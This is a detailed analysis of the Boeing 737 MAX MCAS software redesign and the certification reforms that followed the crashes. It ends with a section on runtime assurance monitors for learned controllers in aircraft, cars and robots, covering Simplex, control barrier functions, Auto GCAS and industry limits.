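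Using the thumb switches now pauses MCAS without giving it a fresh command. Suppose MCAS has made 1 degree of a permitted 2.5-degree movement when the pilot trims nose-up for two seconds, which takes out 0.4 degrees. If the angle of attack is still high and rising when the pilot releases the switch, MCAS can add the remaining 1.5 degrees. The stabilizer ends up

1 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1 degrees

nose-down of where it started. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS takes back the 1.5 degrees it added after the pilot's input, which returns the stabilizer to the position the pilot left it in. Under the old software, the same two-second press would have made another full 2.5 degrees available five seconds later.

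MCAS activated 21 times during the Lion Air captain's last five minutes of flying, commanding about 26 degrees of stabilizer movement in total. A vane stuck at a high value produces at most one event, so the redesigned MCAS could command no more than 2.5 degrees in response to the same fault, even if the comparison between the vanes missed it.

### The maximum command limit

A faulty reading that kept rising and falling could still produce many events, each allowing up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. Boeing added the maximum command limit to handle these repeated activations. The computers record the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates. If the stabilizer later moves a set amount from that position, they automatically disable MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight.

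Boeing set the value so that a pilot can hold the aircraft level and still manoeuvre using the column alone. This means the total mistrim stays below *bE/a*, the most the elevator can counteract, with some elevator travel in reserve.

The correct trim changes during a flight, so the computers take a new reference position after one continuous minute with the autopilot on or five continuous minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold, whichever comes first. By then, the pilots or the autopilot have probably re-trimmed the aircraft. If a fault recurred every six minutes, MCAS would have a new allowance each time, but the pilots would have more than five minutes in between to correct the trim.

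The FAA does not expect the limit to take effect, given the other changes. MCAS also reverses its movement at the end of each event, so the movements should not normally accumulate.

### A second computer checks the first

All these limits depend on a flight control computer carrying out its instructions, which a faulty processor might not do. Boeing and the FAA identified an extremely rare computer fault that could cause a runaway stabilizer, after which safe flight depended on how quickly the pilots stopped it. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) records that certification tests in Boeing's engineering simulator revealed a processor and memory problem, and that Boeing added monitors to detect such failures.

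Only one of the two computers commands the trim at a time. Under the new design, the standby computer calculates the same command from the same data and compares the results. A counter adds up the time they disagree. When the total reaches one second, the standby computer takes over and blocks the other's trim commands. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer moves about 0.27 degrees in that second. It would have moved about 1.08 degrees in the four seconds a pilot was assumed to take to respond.

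This monitor catches errors in the computers' calculations. It would not detect a false vane reading, because both computers use the same data and would produce the same wrong command. The comparison between the vanes catches those errors instead. The monitor does not run during automatic landings or when both computers are flying the aircraft together on autopilot.

Software can't prevent a short circuit from powering the trim motor directly. The FAA found that the stabilizer's wiring did not meet a 2007 rule on keeping such wires apart, so Boeing also had to reroute wires in 12 areas of the aircraft.

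### Three faults under the old and new software

On the Lion Air aircraft, one vane read 21 degrees higher than the other, and the old software kept activating MCAS because it used only the faulty one. With the new software, MCAS would switch off and not move the stabilizer, because a 21-degree difference is nearly four times the threshold for disabling it.

The redesigned MCAS has less protection against a false reading if one vane's electrical circuit breaks. The air data unit detects the break and stops marking that vane's readings as valid. The flight control computers then run MCAS on the remaining vane alone, so they can't compare readings or use a middle value. If the remaining vane's reading later jumps to a falsely high value, MCAS makes one command of up to 2.5 degrees. The old software would have kept making commands if the active computer was using that vane.

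A computer fault can cause a false trim command even when both vanes are working correctly. Pilots used to be the main protection against this, but the second computer now stops the command after about a second.

| Fault | Stabilizer movement under the old software | Stabilizer movement under the 2020 software |
|---|---|---|
| One vane reads 21 degrees too high | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, with no limit on the total | None from MCAS |
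| One vane fails detectably, then the other reads falsely high | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, with no limit on the total | One command of up to 2.5 degrees |
| The active computer sends a false trim command | Continues until the pilots stop it | About 0.27 degrees at the MCAS rate |

The 2.5 degrees in the middle row can still do harm. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a single command of about 2.4 degrees left the pilot pulling with more than 90 pounds of force. The FAA accepts the risk because it considers a second, independent sensor failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That holds only if the failures are independent, but a flock of birds could damage both vanes at once.

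### Two vanes can't outvote each other

The 737 MAX still has only two angle-of-attack vanes, so its computers can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A third vane would let them reject a reading that disagrees with the other two, which is how airliners commonly handle other important data. Critics could fairly ask why an aircraft with this history doesn't have one.

If the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, the computers can switch MCAS off without identifying which vane is right, and the aircraft flies on without MCAS. A third vane would not guarantee protection against bad data. The A330 on Qantas Flight 72 had three, and its flight computers still commanded the nose down in response to incorrect angle-of-attack data.

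The objection is stronger for the other systems that use angle of attack. The aircraft also uses it to correct airspeed and altitude readings and to trigger the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Under the 2020 software, a false reading no longer moves the stabilizer, but the crew may still have a shaking column and two airspeed displays that disagree. Boeing made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every MAX, not just those with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The alert appears when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, and it directs the crew to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The FAA's advisory board approved the redesign but still wanted Boeing to find a longer-term way to give the airspeed alert the right priority, because the vanes can disagree when pilots are already very busy.

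Comparing the two sensors also fails to reveal an error if one workshop has miscalibrated both in the same way. The single-command limit would then be the main protection. To make such an error less likely, the FAA required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service. The sensor's repair manual now also calls for a final independent calibration check.

### Switching off a function that the rules require

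The FAA says Boeing cannot remove MCAS from the MAX without a comparable replacement, because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules. However, the new software disables MCAS in flight whenever the angle-of-attack vanes disagree for long enough.

The rules require a healthy aircraft to have the full column feel. After a single failure, section 25.672 requires only that the aircraft remain safely controllable, and the American and European flight tests described earlier showed that the MAX meets this requirement without MCAS. The crew loses speed trim along with MCAS, but both losses are far less dangerous than a false 2.5-degree command.

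The same reasoning makes Boeing's treatment of a broken circuit harder to defend. If the aircraft is safe enough without MCAS when the vanes disagree, it is also safe enough without MCAS when one vane has failed, so Boeing could have switched MCAS off in both cases. Instead, it kept MCAS and speed trim available when one vane fails, which lets MCAS depend on a single vane again, though now with a limit on the total movement.

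### What Europe and Canada added

EASA (2021) issued its own directive instead of adopting the FAA's. The changes to the aircraft were largely the same, but European and Canadian regulators wanted pilots to be able to silence a stick shaker that activates falsely. The Government of Canada (2021) called it "loud and intrusive" and required a procedure that lets the captain disable it after a sensor failure. Both regulators had airlines put coloured caps on the stick shaker's circuit breakers so crews could find them quickly; the aviation news service ch-aviation reported this about the Canadian directive. EASA also temporarily barred the aircraft from some high-precision landings, according to RadarBox's *EASA concludes that the Boeing 737 MAX is safe*.

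Accounts differ on who asked for better angle-of-attack data. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* reports that EASA, the European regulator, required it as part of agreeing to the aircraft's return. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* says that an unnamed regulator asked Boeing to consider further work but did not make this a condition of flying again. EASA itself said in Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) that Boeing had committed to medium-term improvements "at our insistence". Most likely EASA insisted on a commitment but let the aircraft fly before Boeing had finished the work.

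### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

The redesigned system can usually identify which vane is wrong without a third vane. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected at a given point in the flight. For instance, a healthy vane briefly swings to a high value at liftoff, and its reading should settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If a bird hits a vane, its reading may jump to a very high value and its heater may stop drawing current.

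When a vane fails one of these checks, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an AOA FAIL message shows the pilots which side is at fault. The pilots can also turn off the stick shaker with a switch instead of having to find a circuit breaker.

Boeing searched several million 737 NG and MAX flight records for angle-of-attack sensor failures and concluded that the new monitors would have caught all of them. This is good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of failure that have already happened, including those on the accident flights, but weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds, since the engineers designed the monitors knowing how vanes had failed before. One of those engineers described the switch as a backup in case "something did get past the new monitors".

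Better detection may also make MCAS depend on one vane more often. If the flight control computers treat a vane rejected by the monitors the same way as one with a broken circuit, MCAS will keep operating using the other vane instead of switching off.

The FAA first approved the system as part of the MAX 10, the largest model, which it certified on 20 October 2026. It had certified the smallest, the MAX 7, by early August (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, 2026). Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 aircraft of the earlier MAX models by the end of September (ATC News, *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family*, 2026).

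In 2022, Congress set two deadlines that run from the MAX 10's approval, as the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains. One year after the approval, the agency may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks the enhanced system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, gives the dates as October 2027 and October 2029. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's notice to US operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Until the second deadline, existing aircraft without the changes can keep flying with the 2020 software and the original two-vane system.

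In early December 2026, Canadian and European regulators were still reviewing the MAX 10. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Transport Canada expected to finish in early 2027 if the aircraft met all its requirements. The first delivery will go to the Canadian airline WestJet.

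## Would today's certification rules catch a similar change?

Under today's rules, the FAA would be more likely to learn of a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS in March 2016, but it is less certain that anyone would have to repeat the safety analysis. Several of the new protections apply only to failures rated hazardous or catastrophic, and the manufacturer makes the initial rating.

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) recounts that before the crashes, Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restricted delegation without ending it and told the FAA to demand more information from manufacturers. The FAA adopted a new rule on safety assessments in August 2024.

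In a hypothetical case that tests these reforms, a manufacturer is developing a new version of an old airliner. Its automatic trim function moves the stabilizer at 0.3 degrees per second, by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when speed, angle of attack and g-force are all high. A year before the planned certification date, test pilots find a problem near the stall. The company raises the limit to 2.4 degrees, extends the function to slow flight and drops the g-force condition, so a single angle-of-attack sensor can now trigger it. As in the earlier examples, the pilot can hold the nose level against up to 1.5 degrees of mistrim.

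### Would the company have to tell the FAA?

Section 105 of the Act instructs the FAA to require "safety critical information" from anyone seeking or holding approval for a large airliner design. The information falls into five categories:

- how any system works and fails, if it can operate a safety-critical control or change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew
- how the autopilot and autothrottle work, how they fail, and how they show the crew which mode they are in
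- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it
- the system safety assessments for systems in the first two categories, and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The fourth category applies to the invented function whatever its severity rating, because the aircraft needs the function to meet the handling rules. But the category covers only the handling problem, not the software that corrects it, so a company could report that the column gets too light near the stall without mentioning the 2.4-degree figure.

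That figure belongs in the first category. In a January 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the FAA explained that this category includes automatic trim and similar systems whose failure or erroneous activation would pose a hazardous or catastrophic risk. The FAA's list is not exhaustive, and the Act also covers any system that "otherwise changes the flight path", so a company that rated a false trim command as only major would have a weak case for excluding its function. Boeing had used the hazardous class in its assessment of MCAS, so even a rule limited to hazardous and catastrophic risks would have covered it.

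Under the proposal, the company would submit this information within a year of applying or six months before its requested certification date, whichever came first. It would then have three business days to report anything that would "materially alter" the submission. The FAA defines such a change as one that could affect a showing of compliance, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's own level of involvement. The invented change qualifies on the first ground, because the company now relies on the function to meet the stall rules.

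Boeing approved the MCAS redesign on Wednesday 30 March 2016. Under a three-day deadline, the FAA would have had the details by Monday 4 April. But Boeing sent the agency no certification documents describing the larger limit.

The company would still decide when the three days begin. A draft FAA notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, which is only guidance, says applicants need not report speculative changes but should tell the agency once a change is more likely than not to go into the design. Engineers can work on an idea for months before anyone admits it has reached that point.

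A useful provision of the proposal would require manufacturers of aircraft already in service to give the FAA any safety-critical information they know and have not yet submitted. A company would count as knowing something if any of its managers knew it, or if any employee authorised to act for the FAA did. With MCAS, an authorised representative knew of engineers' concerns that never reached the agency. Under the proposal, the company would have to report such concerns if they amounted to safety-critical information.

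None of these details were binding by early 2026. *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2024) gave the public more time to respond. In February 2026, more than five years after the Act, a tracker of federal rules listed no final version of the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). The Act requires the FAA to impose the duty, so without a final rule much depends on older certification requirements and on what FAA staff ask for in each project.

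Two other requirements offer limited help. The Act told the FAA to make companies list all new systems and intended changes in a single document when they apply to amend a design. The invented change came too late for that list, and the Act expressly lets companies make further changes afterwards. The U.S. Code also requires applicants to certify that the design data they submit show compliance, but a company that had misjudged the danger could sign in good faith.

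### Would it have to repeat the hazard assessment?

Telling the FAA about a change does not by itself reopen the analysis. The Act gives the agency two ways to make that happen.

At a series of milestones during certification, the FAA must consider whether a system has changed so much that it has become novel or unusual. If the existing rules don't suit the system, the FAA can write a special condition, a rule for that one design. MCAS might have qualified, since the regulations had never accounted for using the stabilizer to change how the control column feels. The FAA proposes to tie the milestones to the dates when companies submit their hazard and safety assessments. But the company proposes those dates, and a late change could come after most of them.

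Section 115 of the Act is more direct. Under it, the FAA must require a company that is amending an existing design to assess each significant change, including its effects on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. The company must update the assessment when it makes further significant changes. The FAA decides which changes are significant, rather than the engineers who made them. Boeing's judgement that high speed was still the critical case would therefore not have settled whether the change was significant, provided the FAA knew that the question needed deciding.

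In August 2024 the FAA said it was still carrying out section 115, partly by revising the safety assessment guidance described earlier, which asks manufacturers to consider late crew responses. The FAA also presents this guidance as a response to a 2014 NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology.

The invented function's rating depends on the assumed pilot response time, as it did in the earlier example with a 2.5-degree limit. A pilot who takes eight seconds to respond faces the full 2.4 degrees, which is more than the elevator can counteract. An engineer who follows the guidance and tests a slow response will therefore find that the failure is catastrophic, while one who tests nothing slower than four seconds will probably rate it hazardous.

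Even the hazardous rating would rule out a single sensor no more reliable than the one in that example. But the company could still meet the target on paper by counting only failures during some rare flight condition, as Boeing did, unless a reviewer objected.

### What did the 2024 rule change?

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect on 26 September 2024. It rewrote section 25.1309, the general rule on equipment and systems, and revised section 25.671 on flight controls. Section 25.1309 now bans catastrophic single failures and has a separate class for hazardous failures, as the European rules already did. The section also applies to any system that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules, including both MCAS and the invented trim function.

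The more substantial change concerns hidden failures, which the FAA calls latent: those that nobody detects when they happen. Suppose a monitor exists to block false trim commands. It fails silently once in a million hours, and mechanics test it every 10,000 hours. By the end of that interval there is about a 1 in 100 chance that it has already failed, and the average over the interval is 1 in 200. If false commands arise once in 10 million hours, a false command and a dead monitor will coincide at a rate of

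1/200 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 in 2 billion per flight hour.

On average, this meets the target of 1 in a billion for catastrophic failures. But a few aircraft are flying with no working monitor, one fault away from a crash, and neither the crew nor the mechanics know which ones.

The new rule deals with this when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The company must show that adding another layer of protection is impractical; that with the hidden failure already present, a catastrophe would still be rarer than about 1 in 100,000 flight hours; and that the combined probability of the relevant hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000. In the example, mechanics would have to test the monitor every 1,000 hours instead of every 10,000. The company must eliminate other significant hidden failures if practical, or else minimize the time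 they stay hidden, unless the system would meet the catastrophic and hazardous targets even with the hidden failure present.

These provisions would do little to catch the invented change or MCAS, because in both cases one active sensor fault is enough to cause the problem, without any hidden failure. The relevant rule is the single-failure ban, which applies only if someone has rated the result catastrophic.

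The flight-control rule now also requires the aircraft to indicate when the pilot's primary controls are close to the limit of what they can do, and to alert the crew when the flight control system enters a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles. The FAA wrote the first requirement mainly for fly-by-wire aircraft, whose pilots can't feel the control surfaces through a mechanical link. A pilot pulling against MCAS with 90 pounds of force already had that information.

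The FAA did not change section 25.672, the rule on stability augmentation that comes closest to limiting an automatic function's authority. The aircraft maker Bombardier suggested removing the section's requirement that the aircraft stay controllable after a single failure, arguing that section 25.1309 could cover such failures. The FAA kept the requirement, replying that it goes further than section 25.1309. Regulators are still discussing common guidance on how to apply it.

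A company developing a new version of an old aircraft may not have to meet the 2024 rule. The rule applies to such projects when the design change counts as significant for the whole product under the Changed Product Rule. If the hypothetical trim function is not significant in that sense, the company could keep using the older version of section 25.1309. It would still have to meet the long-standing single-failure requirements for flight controls, which also applied to the 737 MAX.

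### Who would review the change?

The Act requires safety-critical information to go to the FAA itself, even where the agency has delegated the related certification work. The FAA had delegated the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's authorised employees, so this requirement closes one of the gaps that let the larger limit escape the FAA's scrutiny.

Section 106 of the Act also bars the FAA from delegating findings of compliance or the review of a safety assessment for a critical design feature until the FAA has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. FAA specialists would have to accept the assumed four-second response before the company's own employees could approve anything that depended on it. The Act defines a critical feature as one whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic, and it exempts work that the FAA considers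 routine.

This could still fail if the FAA validated the assumptions for the 0.6-degree version and then delegated the rest. Its staff would have no reason to look again unless they heard about the increase to 2.4 degrees. It therefore matters that the proposed disclosure rule covers changes that could affect the FAA's level of involvement.

The Act also gives authorised employees some protection. The FAA must approve each new appointment, which manufacturers could previously make themselves, and supervisors at airliner manufacturers face civil penalties if they interfere with the employees' work for the agency. The U.S. Code requires the FAA to convene a team when a company applies for a type certificate, including specialists in human factors, flight controls, software and systems design. Such a team would be well placed to notice that a function had become too powerful to rely on its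 sensor. Nobody at the FAA was in that position when the agency received details of MCAS in scattered documents.

| Reform | Status | What it would do about the invented change | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of system changes at application | Ordered by the 2020 Act | Nothing, because the change comes later | Not applicable |
| Disclosure of later changes | Proposed in 2024, not final in February 2026 | Put it before the FAA within three business days | When the company considers the change likely, and whether it calls it material |
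| New assessment of significant changes | FAA still carrying it out in August 2024 | Force a new hazard assessment | Whether the FAA learns of the change and calls it significant |
| Single-failure ban in section 25.1309 | In force since September 2024, but not for every amended design | Rule out the single sensor | Whether the company rates the failure catastrophic |
| Limit on delegation | In force | Make FAA staff check the pilot assumptions | Whether the failure counts as hazardous or worse |

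The severity rating matters in the last two rows and can affect the second. It is also the item most likely to be out of date, because an increase in authority can turn a major failure into a catastrophic one. A company that mistakenly keeps its old rating could bypass several protections at once. Section 115 is the best safeguard against this because it would require the company to reassess the rating.

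### What did manufacturers object to?

Nearly every organisation that commented on the safety assessment rule asked the FAA to match the European version more closely. Two sets of requirements would mean two sets of analyses for the same aircraft, with no obvious gain in safety. The FAA largely agreed and rewrote much of the rule.

Avionics maker Garmin objected to the cost of the limit on hidden failures. The FAA had proposed to apply the 1-in-1,000 figure to every significant hidden failure, even if three or four other things also had to go wrong before anyone was in danger. The FAA moved the figure into guidance for most hidden failures and kept it as a requirement only for the two-failure catastrophes described above. This concession seems reasonable, because the risk is greatest when just one more failure would cause a crash.

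Canada's regulator wanted the FAA to treat any failure that kills someone as catastrophic. The FAA declined because this would have departed from European guidance and established practice. A failure that kills one passenger can therefore still count as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the rules allow a single fault to cause it if that fault is rare enough.

The FAA answered that the rule would cost manufacturers little or nothing extra. They already had to meet the European requirements, and most of the rule's provisions were already industry practice or standard FAA conditions. The European regulator had adopted its version of the main severity rules in 2003 and the hidden-failure criteria in January 2020.

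That is a good answer on cost, but it weakens the case that the rule would catch another MCAS. Boeing needed European approval for the MAX under rules that already banned catastrophic single failures, and it got that approval with an incorrect hazard rating for MCAS.

The FAA also expects the disclosure proposal to cost little, because companies already submit most of the information in some form. It chose the three-day deadline partly to avoid delay, reasoning that a late change disrupts the schedule less if the agency learns of it quickly. The MAX case supports this, because answering a few days of difficult questions in April 2016 would have cost Boeing far less than the grounding did.

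### How have the reforms worked so far?

There is little evidence, and more of it concerns the protection of employees than late design changes. Section 103 of the Act set up an expert panel to examine manufacturers' delegated organisations, and in February 2024 the panel published a report on Boeing with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised employees, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But it also found that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first, and an engineer would have reason to consider both before questioning a change to a flight-control function.

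The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) also extends the agency's rules on formal safety management by requiring companies that hold production certificates to run an organised system for finding and managing hazards. Such a system could give a manufacturer the independent challenge that the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find at Boeing, though a company can have the procedures and still ignore the hazards it finds.

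The closest thing to a real test was the Boeing 777X, another new version of an older airliner. In a May 2021 letter, which The Seattle Times reported the following month, the FAA refused to begin official certification flights. The aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots during a test flight in December 2020, and Boeing was proposing late changes to the flight control hardware and software. The agency said the design was not mature enough and asked for more data. The case shows that the FAA was more willing to stop a project over flight controls. But FAA staff already knew about the pitch event and the proposed changes, so it doesn't show that the agency would find out about a change the manufacturer considered too minor to mention.

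## Can limits make a learned controller safe in an aircraft, car or robot?

The certification methods described so far assume that engineers can explain why their software behaves as it does. Engineers can't do this for a learned controller, which gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. The controller may be a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) points out that nobody can trace those weights back to the aircraft's requirements.

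Engineers can still limit what such a controller may command. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller before the machine leaves a safe region. This works well where engineers can define that region in measurable terms and have a reliable way to keep the machine inside it. Keeping an aircraft clear of the ground comes close to meeting both conditions, but many jobs for cars and robots do not.

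### Checking a command before it takes effect

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a version that repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the machine would be a moment later if it carried out that command.
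3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command passes unchanged.
4. If not, a switch hands control to the backup.

The monitor checks every command the same way, whether it comes from a neural network, conventional software or a person. A company can therefore retrain its controller without verifying the monitor again. The monitor is also easier to verify than the controller, because it only has to keep the machine safe, not do the job well.

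The safe region must contain only states from which the machine can go on avoiding a collision indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time, so the safe region has to exclude that state.

Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, which leaves the onboard computer little to do. For complicated machines, though, the calculation becomes infeasible or gives a region much smaller than the true one. The onboard computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from each new position and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. With this method, even the backup can be unverified software. If the backup fails to produce a new plan that passes the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed.

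Because the monitor checks the state each command would leave the machine in, it also limits the cumulative effect of repeated commands. In the invented aircraft from earlier, the pilot can hold the nose level against 1.5 degrees of mistrim. If the monitor's safe region ended there, it would block any command that took the mistrim past 1.5 degrees, whether it was the first or the twentieth. Neither a timer nor a switch press would reset the limit. However, the monitor would have to keep recalculating the correct trim during the flight.

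### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, whereas a control barrier function restricts the controller more tightly as the machine nears the edge of the safe region. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and describes applications to walking robots and automotive safety systems. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets researchers operate a swarm of robots remotely, also filters commands this way.

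The engineer first chooses a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. A command *u* is acceptable only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive number that the engineer picks. Far from danger *h* is large, so the command may reduce it quickly. At the edge *h* is zero, so the command may not reduce it at all. The filter then chooses the acceptable command closest to the one the controller proposed.

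Take a car at distance *d* from a wall, moving towards it at speed *v*, with brakes that can slow it by at most *b*. It needs a distance of *v²/2b* to stop, so a suitable function is the distance left over after a full stop:

*h* = *d* − *v²/2b*.

If *u* is the car's acceleration, with braking counted as negative, then *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu/b*. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *u* gives

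*u* ≤ *b*(*γh/v* − 1).

Suppose *γ* is 0.5 per second and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The learned controller wrongly treats the wall as open road and keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Distance to wall | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car does |
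|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 | Accelerates at 2, as commanded |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | Holds its speed |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | Brakes at half strength |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | Brakes at full strength |

The inequality never requires more braking than the car has, because full braking keeps *h* constant. A Simplex monitor would have let the car accelerate in each of the first three rows, then applied the brakes fully near the edge, and passengers would notice the difference. The smoother method needs more computing power, and the engineer still has to choose *γ*. Doubling *γ* to 1 would let the car hold its speed at 60 metres instead of braking.

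### From research to an aviation standard

ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, adopted runtime assurance for drones in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for drones but allows use in parts of crewed aircraft. In its design, four verified parts surround the unverified controller: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions.

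The designer sets two thresholds. Crossing the inner one starts the recovery, and the system has failed if it crosses the outer one. The gap between them has to allow for every delay from the sensor measurement to the end of the recovery. If the car in the example is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs half a second to detect the danger and switch to the backup, it covers 10 metres before the backup takes over. Recovery therefore has to be triggered 50 metres from the wall instead of 40.

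ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies. If *M* is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble, and *R* the set in which some recovery function can deal with it, then

coverage = *M* ∩ *R*,

the conditions that belong to both. A drone that can detect a failing battery anywhere but can land only on open ground has no coverage over a forest. The designer must make sure that the system operates only within its coverage.

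As with other aircraft software, engineers must verify the four parts around the complex controller more rigorously when a failure could do more harm. The standard advises companies against shipping a poor controller and leaving the monitor to catch its mistakes, which this arrangement could tempt them to do. A poor controller gives the monitor more chances to miss a dangerous command. Suppose a monitor misses one in 10,000. If the controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, one gets through every 10 million hours, but if it gives one every hour, one gets through every 10,000 hours.

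### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. ASTM uses it as its worked example of runtime assurance, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It gives control back to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

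In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A system that can do this has extensive control authority, and it could kill people if it activated by mistake near the ground or another aircraft. Its developers therefore ranked their requirements in an order that Hobbs and colleagues admit looks backwards: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or if the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. It also must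 not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, whereas the original MCAS kept acting on readings from a failed sensor.

The developers also had to define "do not interfere" numerically. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was descending at least 1,350 feet every 1.5 seconds. The ranking also made practical sense, because protection doesn't help if pilots disable it. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off.

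Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 flew into the ground under control, killing 24 people, according to a test engineer quoted by DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of such F-16 crashes, but the tallies of saves can't confirm that figure because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

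This is strong evidence that a monitor can take over a fast aircraft at the last moment and save it, but weaker evidence about learned controllers. Trained pilots seldom put an aircraft on course to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to act. With a badly trained network, the monitor might have to act every few minutes, in situations that no pilot would have got into.

### Fixed limits on cars and robots

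Some limits on cars and robots are simpler because they restrict the command without predicting where it will lead. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, allows a car's lane-keeping function to produce at most 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. That acceleration may increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

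If a lane-keeping system wrongly steered as hard as these limits allow on a straight road, the car would move about 0.8 metres sideways in the first second. After two seconds it would have moved 4.4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. Almost anyone can apply the 50 newtons of force needed to override the steering. The limits give an attentive driver about a second to do this, but they do little for a driver who is looking at a phone.

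Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from comma.ai, uses a learned model to choose the car's path. On cars that it steers by torque, separate and much simpler code blocks any command that exceeds limits on the amount of torque or how fast it changes. The developers can retrain the model without changing this code. But the code does not check for a lorry in the next lane, so it would allow a gentle drift towards one.

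The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, limits both speed and force. It restricts a robot to 250 millimetres per second when someone operates it by hand at reduced speed inside its fenced area. Where robots and people share a workspace, it limits the force and pressure of any contact between them. A robot run by a general-purpose AI model can work under the same limits, since they do not depend on what produced the command. The limits protect people from being struck or crushed, but they would not stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine, because its speed and force would be the same as with the right one.

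### False data, unknown limits and nowhere to stop

A verified monitor can still make a wrong decision if its data are wrong. If a monitor had supervised MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 using the same faulty angle-of-attack vane, it would have allowed the nose-down command because the reading indicated a stall. A backup designed for stall recovery would also have pushed the nose down.

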